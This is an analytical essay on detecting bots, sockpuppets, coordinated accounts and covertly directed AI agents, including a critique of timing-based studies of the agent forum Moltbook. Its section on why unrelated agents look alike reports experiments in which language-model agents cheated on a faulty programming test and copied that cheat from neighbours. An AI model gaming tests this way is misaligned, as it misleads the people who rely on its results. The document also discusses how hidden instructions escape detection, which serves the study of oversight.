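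A classifier uses whatever best separates the two groups in its training data. When one team gathers humans from earthquake tweets and another gathers bots from spam campaigns, the groups differ in topic, year, language and popularity as well as in automation. The labels don't specify which of these differences matters, and a classifier that relied on topic would mistake people who never mentioned an earthquake for bots. In the terms of the previous section, P and Q are then two collections of accounts, and a large distance between them may reflect only how researchers collected the accounts.

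Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning, and it is common. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake news dataset, treats the success of a very simple classifier as a warning about the dataset. Hays and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the success of their one-question rules, which they did not propose as working detectors.

### The dispute over misconceptions

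Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include cresci-2017's lead author and two of Botometer's developers, answered their critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They objected that the verified badge had helped determine the labels in TwiBot-20, so a rule that used the badge was bound to look good. They also thought it unfair to compare a trivial rule trained on one dataset with a general detector, and complained that Hays and colleagues had ignored earlier work on the same weaknesses.

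The objection about the badge is correct, but it supports the criticism. Hays and colleagues had already pointed out that the labels depended on the badge, and a complex model can exploit the badge just as a simple rule can. The complaint about earlier work also implies that the weaknesses are real. Cresci and colleagues agree that detectors trained on labeled accounts generalize poorly. Their better objection is that Hays and colleagues tested only these detectors but criticized bot detection as a whole. Other methods look for suspicious similarities within groups of accounts and need no labels.

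Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a bot. Two other critics, Gallwitz and Kreil, had tested a popular detector on members of Congress and Nobel laureates. Cresci and colleagues replied that staff often run such accounts with special software. They define a bot as any account that is totally or partially automated, while Rauchfleisch and Kaiser count only fully automated accounts. If a senator's office schedules tweets, the account is a bot only under the broader definition, so whether a detector is right to flag it depends on which definition the evaluator uses.

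Botometer's developers, Yang and colleagues, were right to warn that accuracy would fall on unfamiliar accounts, which they gave as their reason for continuing to update the tool. They also made most of the training data public, which allowed Hays and colleagues to find the flaws. They had some reason to accuse critics of cherry-picking accounts with many errors, because a hand-picked sample can make any detector look inaccurate. That objection does not apply to the leave-one-out test, which covered ten datasets.

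### What language models changed

Older bots were often easy to recognize because their text was repetitive or clumsy. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) described a group of Twitter bots that apparently used ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often included when it refused a request. Most of the accounts they found probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, but some suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites. Those links led them to 1,140 bots, which they named fox8 after one of the sites.

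Botometer caught almost none of the bots. Yang and Menczer then tried OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, averaging its scores over each account's tweets. At the best threshold, this method reached an F1 of 0.84 on a dataset with equal numbers of bots and humans. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave a high score even to "amen".

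The fox8-23 dataset, built from the fox8 bots, became the standard test for detectors of accounts run by language models. Its labels are better than most because the bots revealed themselves by posting ChatGPT's refusals, though this method could catch only careless operators. The human accounts are more of a problem because they differ from the bots in when and how researchers collected them. Yang and Menczer took 1,140 of them from four older datasets, with tweets from years before ChatGPT, which ensured that the humans had not used it.

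### The detectors of 2026

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.46% accuracy on fox8-23. Its detector combines three kinds of data: an account's profile, its sequence of posts, retweets and replies, and scores from two detectors of AI-written text. But accuracy was also 98.46% with profile data alone. Profile data include the account's creation date, follower count and time zone, any of which could reveal that an account came from the older collections used as the source of human accounts. Wang and colleagues split the dataset at random into training and test accounts, so their result can't show whether the detector recognizes bots or just the collections the accounts came from.

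They found the same pattern on a second dataset, BotSim-24, where the full system reached 97.50% and the profile alone reached 99.00%. The sequence of posts, retweets and replies, the only purely behavioral signal of the three, reached 55% alone. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BotSim*, built this dataset by mixing real human accounts with simulated bots run by language models, partly because they considered human judgment of accounts no longer reliable. Simulation guarantees correct labels, but it gives a detector another possible shortcut, the difference between a simulation and a real website. Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, found that their own simulated bots differed from both real bots and real humans in language and network connections.

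Another response to language models is to ignore the text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, used 24 features such as account age, follower counts and username structure. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, these gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text features. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to resemble human ones, the text-based AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the test accounts. The history-based AUC could not change, because none of the 24 features depends on what a tweet contains.

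Katyal's accounts date from 2017 and 2018, and no language model ran any of them. People labeled the accounts by reviewing their profiles, so they saw much of the information that the detector used. The humans were also unusually prominent, as 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The AUC barely moved when Katyal removed the badge and five other profile features, so the badge alone does not explain the result. Account age, the most important feature, may be less useful against more recent bots. In Katyal's data, the bot accounts were on average almost three years newer than the human accounts, but most of the fox8 bot accounts were more than seven years old.

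*MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) uses language models as the detectors. Three copies of a model each examined one part of an account's record, either its behavior, its language or its background, and a fourth combined their reports. The accounts and labels came from TwiBot-22, a large Twitter dataset, and the paper does not explain how the dataset's creators assigned the labels. Of the 585 test accounts, 421 were bots. The system classified 70% of the accounts correctly, compared with 58% for a single model and 73% for a conventional classifier. Calling every account a bot would have been correct for 72%, with a higher F1 than the system's (0.84 against 0.80). Zhao and Qi did not make this comparison, because their simplest baseline called every account human.

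Their main example of a success shows how much the results depend on correct labels. The account had an academic's profile and nine collected tweets, including a thank-you and news of a paper. A single model classified it as human. The combined system classified it as a bot because there was so little evidence of a person behind it, which matched the dataset's label. If that label is wrong, the system mistook a real person for a bot and the error was counted as a success.

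The most demanding of these tests used detectors trained on older datasets to classify accounts in newer ones. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained on 13 datasets and tested on TwiBot-20 and fox8-23. On fox8-23, four conventional classifiers had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans) between 23% and 36%, worse than random guessing. The new method first has a language model summarize each account's posts, then penalizes the detector for retaining information about which dataset an account came from. It reached 96% accuracy on fox8-23 and 80% on TwiBot-20.

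This is much better evidence than a random split provides, and it suggests that discouraging shortcuts during training helps. But it is incomplete. Three of the four sources of fox8-23's humans also appear among the 13 training datasets, so only its bots are certain to come from a new source. On TwiBot-20, the method did slightly worse than the single question about the verified badge, although that rule had an advantage because Hays and colleagues trained it on TwiBot-20 itself.

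### From bots to agents

A bot detector estimates whether software is running an account, which is already known for an AI agent. A perfect bot detector would give the same high score to an agent that follows its published instructions and to one whose operator secretly dictates its opinions. It also would not detect whether a provider had swapped the model or a developer had trained in a hidden goal.

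Accounts that mix human and automated work most resemble a covertly directed agent, and Botometer handled them poorly. Yang and colleagues give the example of a person who writes posts like an ordinary user but uses a script to publish them through many accounts. Such accounts tended to score around 0.5, which is little help in classifying them.

The general method still applies to agents. An observer can turn an agent's timestamps, text and tool calls into features, train a classifier and choose a threshold. But the training examples must be labeled by whether each agent was covertly controlled, and existing bot datasets lack those labels. Collecting only controlled agents that expose themselves would limit the dataset to careless controllers, as with fox8. Human reviewers would probably label agents no more accurately than they labeled bots, since they would have to guess which agents were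 covertly controlled.

Researchers can instead create the labels by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a secret instruction. If all the controlled agents used one harness and all the others used a different one, a classifier could get a nearly perfect score by recognizing the harness. Randomly assigning the secret instructions within each combination of model, harness and task prevents this. Testing on a harness and a type of controller absent from the training data would show whether the detector generalizes. Trying a one-question classifier first takes little effort, and it would have exposed the earthquake problem years earlier.

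## Can statistics show that accounts share a controller?

Bot detectors judge each account separately. An observer can also compare accounts to see whether two are too similar to have separate owners. This can reveal a shared controller even when each account looks ordinary by itself.

Suppose one account in 1,000 uses a certain odd spelling. Finding it in one account gives no evidence about control. If two accounts have separate owners who acquired their habits independently, the chance that both use the spelling is 1 in a million. If one person writes both and always spells the word that way, the chance is 1 in 1,000, so the shared spelling is 1,000 times as likely under a common controller. In general, under the same assumptions, a shared habit with frequency f gives a likelihood ratio of 1/f, so rarer habits are stronger evidence.

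### Sockpuppets in comment sections

In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied sockpuppets, which they defined as accounts whose owner also runs at least one other account. Disqus, a commenting service, gave them complete records from nine communities, including CNN, Breitbart and a music site. The records covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts, and included an anonymized IP address (the sender's network address) for each post.

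Kumar and colleagues had no labeled sockpuppets, so they counted two accounts as sockpuppets if both posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other in the same discussion, and this happened in at least three discussions. People behind one office or national network can share an address, so the researchers first excluded the busiest 5% of addresses and the 5% of accounts that used the most addresses. They identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of which were pairs.

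They then trained classifiers for two tasks. The first was to decide whether a single account was a sockpuppet, and the AUC was only 0.68. The second was to choose which of two accounts had the same owner as a known sockpuppet, and the AUC was 0.90 (0.91 in the paper's results section). The ordinary accounts in both tasks resembled the sockpuppets in number of posts and choice of discussions, so the classifiers could not succeed just by relying on the tendency of sockpuppets to post more.

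Single accounts were hard to classify because sockpuppets differed so little from ordinary users. The word "I" and similar pronouns made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words and 7.4% of ordinary users' words. Pairs of sockpuppets differed much more from pairs of ordinary users. Two sockpuppets with the same owner had both posted in an average of 6.57 comment threads, compared with 0.33 for random pairs of ordinary users.

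But timing and shared discussions had helped define the labels, so their success as predictors is partly circular. Activity features alone, including the number of threads the two accounts had in common and the usual time between posts, gave an AUC of about 0.86 for pairs. Kumar and colleagues had chosen the minimum of three discussions because the paired accounts were closest in timing and post length at that threshold. Matching the ordinary accounts by discussion weakens this objection but does not remove it. A controller who kept two accounts in separate discussions, or used a different connection for each, would have counted as two ordinary users.

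Other evidence suggests most of the labels were right. The rule did not use email addresses, yet the private addresses of paired sockpuppets were 50% more similar than those of random pairs. The AUC is therefore informative about controllers careless enough to meet the rule, but much less so about careful ones.

The pair test also used equal numbers of true and false partners. CNN's 846,436 users form about 358 billion possible pairs, but the rule found only 523 sockpuppet groups among those users. Even a false positive rate of one in a million would wrongly flag about 358,000 pairs. Comparing accounts works best when an observer already suspects one of them or can otherwise narrow the search.

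### Finding coordinated groups

Coordination detection extends the comparison to a whole population of accounts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes the usual procedure. An analyst chooses a type of behavior, such as sharing images, and records which accounts shared which items. The analyst then links accounts that shared similar sets of items and uses an algorithm to find clusters of linked accounts. According to the paper, sharing several of the same memes is not necessarily suspicious if they are very popular.

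The analyst therefore needs a null model, a description of how similar accounts would be without coordination. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, built one for retweets, hashtags and links on Twitter. For each pair of accounts, they calculated a similarity between 0 and 1, giving rare items more weight. They then, in effect, wrote every use of a hashtag on a card, shuffled the cards and dealt each account as many as it had before. This keeps each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity but breaks any connection between accounts. The p-value is the share of 100,000 random deals in which the pair is at least as similar as in the real data.

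In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random deals gave a similarity that high for the less active pair, but over 90% did for the more active pair, because two accounts that use hundreds of hashtags will share many popular ones by chance. The median similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500.

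Silva and colleagues conclude that the less active pair is likely coordinated, but a p-value below 0.01 is not enough to establish this. They examined roughly 800,000 linked pairs, and about 8,000 of those would have p-values below 0.01 by chance alone.

The method ranks accounts by multiplying p-values across the three types of item and across all of an account's partners. On nine operations that platforms had identified, the ranking's mean AUC was about 0.75, but it ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The null model doesn't account for topics or timing, so accounts with the same interests can look coordinated.

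Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, showed that detecting coordination depends heavily on the null model. They measured how closely in time pairs of accounts acted on the same item, across 26 known operations and seven types of action, such as replying or reposting. They calculated how often an operation's signal was strong enough for a practical test to detect.

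| What the null model keeps from the real data | Cases in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| The period in which that type of action took place | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's active dates and usual hours | 54% |
| The times at which all accounts acted on each item | 36% |

A null model that accounts for more of the ordinary timing leaves less evidence of coordination. The last figure is probably too low, because many items had only two users in the data, so there was nothing to compare them with. The figures from the first two null models are probably too high, and the control accounts also appeared synchronized under those models.

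Large groups are much easier to find than small ones because weak evidence from many pairs of accounts adds up. Iannucci and colleagues gave each pair a score of −ln p − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. The score averages zero for independent accounts. For a small group of k accounts among n, a practical test needs the average score inside the group to exceed about √n/(k − 1). For 100 accounts among 10,000, the threshold is about 1, or a typical p-value of 0.13 instead of the 0.37 expected by chance. For ten accounts, it is about 11, or a typical p-value of 5 or 6 in a million. The formula assumes that the pairs provide independent evidence.

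A dense cluster of accounts is not enough to show that they share a controller. The algorithms found clusters denser than expected by chance in almost every case, even when the cluster did not match the operation. Iannucci and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which evidence of coordination between states disappeared once the researchers included ordinary accounts for comparison.

### Recognizing a writer

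Stylometry infers who wrote a text from its wording. Many writers use "since" and "because" interchangeably, but in different proportions. Arvind Narayanan explains in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that one such preference reveals very little, but enough of them together form a profile. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt used a set of 557 features in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), 403 of them the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of". The rest included measures of punctuation, letter combinations and parts of speech. Function words depend less on the topic than other words do, which helps when one person writes about politics on one account and cooking on another.

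Accuracy falls as the number of candidate authors grows. The simplest method Brennan and colleagues tested was 63% accurate with 5 candidates and 25% accurate with 40, although their best methods did considerably better. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried 100,000 candidates in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. Given about three posts from a blog, their program ranked the correct blog first 20% of the time and in the top 20 about 35% of the time. When the program could decline to answer, more than 80% of its answers were correct, but it identified only half as many authors. Accuracy was about 12% when the program had to match two different blogs by the same person, which is closer to the task of linking accounts.

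The writers in these earlier tests were not trying to hide their style. Brennan and colleagues asked 45 people with no training in stylometry to disguise theirs in a 500-word passage. Accuracy in identifying the writer fell from over 95% to about chance, although one method stayed somewhat above it. The change of subject may have caused part of this fall, because the disguised passages described the writers' neighborhoods while the undisguised samples came from school and work. When the same people imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy, up to 67% of their passages fooled the programs. Someone can therefore make stylometry link an account to the wrong person by imitating that person's style.

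Language models have made linking accounts much more effective. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used these models to summarize each person's posts, search for similar profiles and judge the best candidates. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. With 1,000 candidates, the system found 68.3% of the matches at 90% precision. With 89,000 candidates, it found 55.2%, while an older matching method found 0.1%. Every profile had a true match among the candidates, which makes high precision easier to reach than in a search where a match may not exist.

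The system also used people's jobs, schools and interests. An agent may have no such history, and its operator can invent a different one for each account. Lermen and colleagues' results therefore do not apply directly to agents.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name an author from a single text, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and the username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. It relied on having seen the author's writing in training. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors. A new agent account with no published writing would be similar to those unknown authors.

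The evidence on whether AI rewriting can disguise an author is mixed. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three language models rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models moved every feature in the same direction. A stylometric comparison could match only 14.3% of one model's rewrites to their originals, and it did little better than chance for the other two models. Desai and colleagues, however, found that AI rewriting only partly protected an author, probably because it changes the style but keeps most of the content. Van Nuenen found that the rewritten stories remained close in meaning to the originals.

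### Why unrelated agents look alike

Van Nuenen's result also complicates linking agents. If language models push different people's writing toward one style, accounts that use the same model will look alike even when their owners are unconnected. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses the term "stylistic attractors" for patterns that most models share, though giving a model a different persona can vary its style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) notes that habits from training may persist across very different prompts.

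Each developer's models also have their own habits. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for no more than 35% for eight other developers. A stylometric test of two agents may therefore detect a common developer rather than a common controller. An agent's actions may also help identify its model, as a later section explains.

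The harness adds further similarities. If it wakes every agent on the half hour and gives them the same reply template, unrelated agents will post at the same times and in the same format. The next section examines four linked Moltbook accounts, where we also have to consider such similarities.

Shared instructions can also make agents choose alike. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they weren't told how the system accepted work. When they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A routine sentence in a popular harness could have a similar effect on thousands of agents with different owners.

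Agents also copy one another. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A coordination detector would flag a cluster of connected accounts adopting the same forbidden tactic within a few rounds, even though nobody was directing the agents that copied the planted cheat.

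Searching for copied text would not reliably separate imitation from control. In another of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so the tactic spread without any copied text. The order of events is more useful, because an agent cannot imitate something it has not yet seen. If two agents make the same unusual choice without access to each other's work or a common source, imitation does not explain it, but they may still have the same model or instructions.

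Similarity that continues after the agents move to a new task is harder to interpret, because it can come from something they read earlier as well as from a controller's standing instruction. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one.

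### A fair null model for agents

A fair null model would estimate how alike two agents would be if they had separate controllers but everything else in common. It would have to account for:

- the model, including its version and settings;
- the harness, including its schedule, tools and default instructions;
- the task and any instructions the operator has disclosed;
- how active each agent is, and how popular each item is;
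- daily rhythms and shared events, such as an outage or a busy thread;
- what each agent had read before it acted.

One way to build such a model is to adapt Silva and colleagues' shuffle so that it swaps actions only between agents with the same AI model, harness and task, during the same period and after similar reading. This restriction could greatly change the strength of the evidence. Suppose one account in 1,000 uses a certain phrase, but one in five agents with a particular model and harness does. If two of those agents use the phrase, the likelihood ratio for a common controller is 5, not 1,000.

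The null models of Silva and colleagues and of Iannucci and colleagues cover only part of the list. Iannucci and colleagues note that none of their four models handles both an account's daily rhythm and the spread of a popular item. None of the null models from either group tracks what each account had read. Vaid's results suggest that this omission would be serious for agents, and that the size of the effect depends on the AI model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

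An outsider may be able to infer who developed a model from the style of its text, but the harness and private instructions are harder to infer. Dividing agents into narrow groups also leaves fewer agents to compare within each, which makes real coordination harder to detect.

A null model can also cause an observer to miss real control. If a controller steers 50 agents by planting a post that all of them read, their similar behavior will not look unusual under a null model that assumes the shared reading is innocent. Iannucci and colleagues warn that combining their null models carries the same risk. The observer would have to examine where the post came from as well as how the agents responded to it.

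An observer who can run the agents can again use second copies as the baseline, this time giving them the same material that the suspect agents read. If the copies resemble one another as closely as the suspect agents do, the similarity is no evidence of a hidden controller. If the suspect agents are much more alike than the copies, they probably share an influence that the copies lack, but that influence could be an undisclosed instruction that their operators innocently took from the same template.

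Proof of a common controller would not show that the control was covert. Kumar and colleagues found 403 sockpuppet groups whose accounts had nearly identical display names, so other users could easily guess that the accounts belonged together. A company may also openly run a hundred support agents under its own name.

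## Can timing show that a human is directing an agent?

Many AI agents run on a schedule. Their harness starts them every half hour or every few hours, and they stop once they have worked through their instructions. A person who wants something posted immediately may not wait for the next run, so human direction might show up as posts that are off schedule. An observer could then detect it from timestamps alone. Researchers tried this on a large scale in early 2026 on the agent forum Moltbook.

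### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that keeps an agent's personality, memory and recurring tasks in text files its owner can edit. Within days of the site opening in late January, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and announcing the end of humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and some prominent technologists took the behavior as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

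OpenClaw periodically wakes the agent, which it calls a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the harness gives the model a checklist, and the agent may read the feed, comment, post or do nothing. Sources give different intervals. Li gives a minimum of four hours, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports visits about every four hours. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) quotes Moltbook instructions for agents to check the site if 30 minutes have passed. Owners could also change the interval. The agent instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) recommend the heartbeat for tasks whose timing "can drift slightly".

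The site's security was poor. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes how the security firm Wiz gained access to a database holding about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which the site used to recognize its agents. Anyone with an agent's token could act as that agent. The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

That average is a poor guide to the agents people were reading, because most registered agents never posted. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found that only 20,894 agents had posted anything by February 2. Li counted 18,651 different owner accounts on X in data covering 22,020 active agents, though one person can hold several accounts.

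People could write posts themselves. Desmarais reports in *AI or human?* that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, claimed to have posed as an agent and written one of the site's most viral posts, a manifesto about the end of the "age of humans". It was not yet known whether timestamps could distinguish posts like that one from the rest.

### The coefficient of variation

Li measured how evenly each account spaced its posts. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

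CV = standard deviation of gaps ÷ mean gap.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Three gaps of four hours each give a CV of 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours have the same mean but a CV of 1.3. Dividing by the mean makes an agent that acts every half hour comparable with one that acts every four hours. Li classified accounts with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous.

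The paper exists in two versions that give quite different results. Press reports such as Desmarais's used the first.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the data | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Minimum posts per author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Below 0.5 ("autonomous") | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 ("human-influenced") | 36.8% | 54.8% |

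Most authors posted too rarely to classify. The 9,838 in the later version are 17.6% of the 55,932 authors in the data.

Part of the difference between the versions probably comes from the minimum number of posts. An account that posts at random times can look regular by chance if it has only a few posts. The chance of a CV below 0.5 is about 35% with three posts and about 13% with five, so the later version's stricter minimum is an improvement. But 13% is still uncomfortably close to the 15.3% of authors that the later version classified as autonomous, although accounts with more posts are less likely to look regular by chance.

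The later version also covers fourteen days instead of about ten. A longer record is more likely to include a break or a change of schedule, and either one raises the CV.

### What an irregular record can mean

If an account posts at random moments and at a constant average rate, the gaps between posts follow an exponential distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution equals its mean, so the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps is close to 1. Li's argument holds only if autonomous agents have a CV well below 1.

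An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule will do so only if it posts at most wake-ups. Suppose it posts with probability p each time, independently. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

CV = √(1 − p).

If the agent posts at 10% of its wake-ups (p = 0.1), the CV is √0.9, or about 0.95, almost the same as for random posting. The CV falls below the 0.5 threshold only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that reads the feed every four hours and posts only when it finds something interesting would usually stay above that threshold, even though nobody is directing it.

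Skipped wake-ups alone cannot push the CV above 1, but interruptions can. Suppose an agent runs on a laptop and posts every hour from 8 a.m. until its owner closes the lid after the 8 p.m. post. Each day has twelve one-hour gaps and one twelve-hour gap, which gives a CV of about 1.6. Changing the schedule can also push the CV above 1. If an agent posts every four hours for three days and then every half hour for three days, the CV is about 1.2.

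A person could just as easily produce the opposite error by writing every post in advance and having a program publish one every four hours, which would make the CV 0. Li argues that a regular rhythm is hard to fake because it takes sustained effort, but a scheduling program removes most of that effort, and Li acknowledges that operators could schedule their prompts.

| Posting pattern | Who chose the content | CV | Li's category |
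|---|---|---|---|
| Every four hours without fail | Agent | 0 | Autonomous |
| Every four hours, from a prepared list | Person | 0 | Autonomous |
| One in ten scheduled wake-ups | Agent | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| Random moments | Either | about 1 | Borderline |
| Hourly by day, off at night | Agent | 1.6 | Human-influenced |

Occasional human direction is also hard to detect. If an agent posts every four hours for ten days and its owner dictates one extra post at a random moment, the CV rises from 0 to about 0.1. The CV would not reach 0.5 until the owner had dictated 30 extra posts, each at a random moment in a different gap, and those would make up a third of the agent's posts.

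An owner's standing instructions leave no trace in the timing of an agent's posts. If an owner writes a file telling the agent to praise a cryptocurrency whenever it wakes, and never edits the file again, the agent will post on schedule and score as autonomous. Li's measure can at most detect people who intervene while the agent is running, and such intervention is a small part of the human influence on Moltbook.

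### Tracing the viral themes

Li used the timing categories to trace the origins of six viral themes. For each theme, Li searched by keyword for the earliest matching post or comment and classified its origin by the CV of the account that wrote it. In the first version, the earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with CVs above 1.0. The earliest anti-human post came from an account with a CV of 0.88. The accounts that first mentioned a secret language or used the phrase "my human" had posted too little to classify.

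None of the four originators that could be classified was in the autonomous range, and Li treats this as evidence that people were behind the themes. But if 26.5% of accounts are autonomous, as in the paper's first version, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about 29% of the time. With the later version's 15.3%, that rises to 51%. The result could well occur even if the originators were ordinary accounts.

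The keywords were also broad. The search for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", so the earliest match may not have inspired the posts that became famous. An account's CV describes its whole record, so it can't show whether a person dictated the particular post that matched.

Li attributed the phrase "my human" to the Moltbook platform itself, because its instructions suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with".

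The later version changed the rule for the other themes so that a theme also counts as probably human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half after the site shut down and restarted. On the first version's figures, this would add the anti-human posts, which fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.14%. The reasoning is that people had to reconnect their agents after the restart, so themes that depended on human effort would fade. But people had to reconnect every agent, including those that ran without further help, so a drop could just mean that a different set of owners came back.

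### The shutdown as a test

Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed to check the categories against. The main validation was the shutdown. After its database was found exposed, Moltbook went offline, for 44 hours by Li's account, and reset every agent's token. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had a CV above 1.0, compared with a reported 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first, as one would expect if people were actively running them.

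The 36.9% is almost identical to the first version's share of irregular authors. Using the later version's share, 54.8%, reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, which would still be large if the two groups were otherwise comparable.

The outage itself makes returning agents look irregular. Consider an agent that posts every four hours for the full fourteen days, apart from one 44-hour gap when the site is down. Its CV is about 1.02, just inside the human-influenced range. An agent that joined later, but before the outage, would usually score higher because it would have fewer ordinary gaps to dilute the long one. Agents that posted only before or only after the outage would have no such gap. The procedure Li describes removes gaps shorter than one second but has no step for removing the outage. A group with many agents that were active both before and after the outage, as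 early returners probably are, will therefore have many irregular members, whoever controls them.

The expected result of the test is also unclear. Li's methods section describes the reset as disrupting human prompting, which suggests that human-directed agents should have been slower to return. The introduction instead presents their early return as validation of the timing categories. An agent could return only after its owner noticed the reset and reconnected it. A quick return therefore suggests that the owner was attentive, but such an owner may still let the agent choose its own posts.

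The dates of the outage are also doubtful. It reportedly lasted about 68 hours, from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 UTC on February 3. A gap that long would raise the perfectly regular agent's CV to about 1.6. But the site does not seem to have been inactive the whole time. Li's data include 101 comments from four accounts on February 2, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on February 1–2. If agents were already posting by then, the six hours studied may not have been the first six hours after the site returned.

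Another result seems to conflict with the 87.7%. When Li recalculated the categories over a moving time window, the autonomous share was as low as 9.2% before the shutdown and as high as 47.9% after the restart. If 87.7% of the same accounts were irregular over the same period, at most 12.3% could have been autonomous, so the figures can both be correct only if they cover different accounts or periods. Li explains that newly registered agents raised the autonomous share after the restart, while longer windows lowered it by revealing more irregularity. An agent can therefore count as autonomous in a short window and human-influenced over two weeks without any change in who directs it. For this reason, none of these percentages measures the share of Moltbook that was really autonomous.

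The other two checks did not support the timing measure. Li had a language model rate each post for signs of human influence, such as advertising or unnatural talk about being an AI. The study also recorded how many followers each agent's owner had on X, on the theory that manipulators use disposable accounts. In the first version of the paper, both signals rose slightly with irregular timing, which Li presented as support. In the later version the association almost disappeared, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 for both signals (0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one).

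Li takes this as a sign that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of behavior. That may be true, but then no independent signal confirms that the timing categories reflect human direction.

### Four accounts and a 12-second gap

The study's strongest evidence of human control came from comparing the timing of comments across accounts. In the initial data, four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. Nearly all of their comments with usable timestamps (118,199) appeared on February 5. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. About three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concluded that one person ran all four accounts with a script.

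The short gap suggests that the four accounts may have a common controller. They commented on average about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If two unconnected programs each waited a random time with that average, the median gap between their comments would be about eight minutes. But programs that watch the same feed of new posts tend to reach each post at about the same time, even if they have different owners. The accounts also made more than one comment a second between them on February 5, so some close pairs would occur by chance. Shuffling comment times within each account's busy periods, as in coordination detection, would show how short a gap to expect without a common controller.

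Even without that test, the accounts' shared burst on one day is good evidence of a common cause, most likely a common operator. It is weaker evidence of who that operator was or what they wanted.

These accounts also show a problem with treating automated posting as a sign of autonomy. If Li is right, they are the clearest case of human control in the study, even though a machine did all the posting. *When Agents Talk* describes two spam campaigns that posted even faster, peaking at about 5,000 posts in a minute. A person presumably decided to send those posts, although nobody typed them by hand.

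### What later studies found

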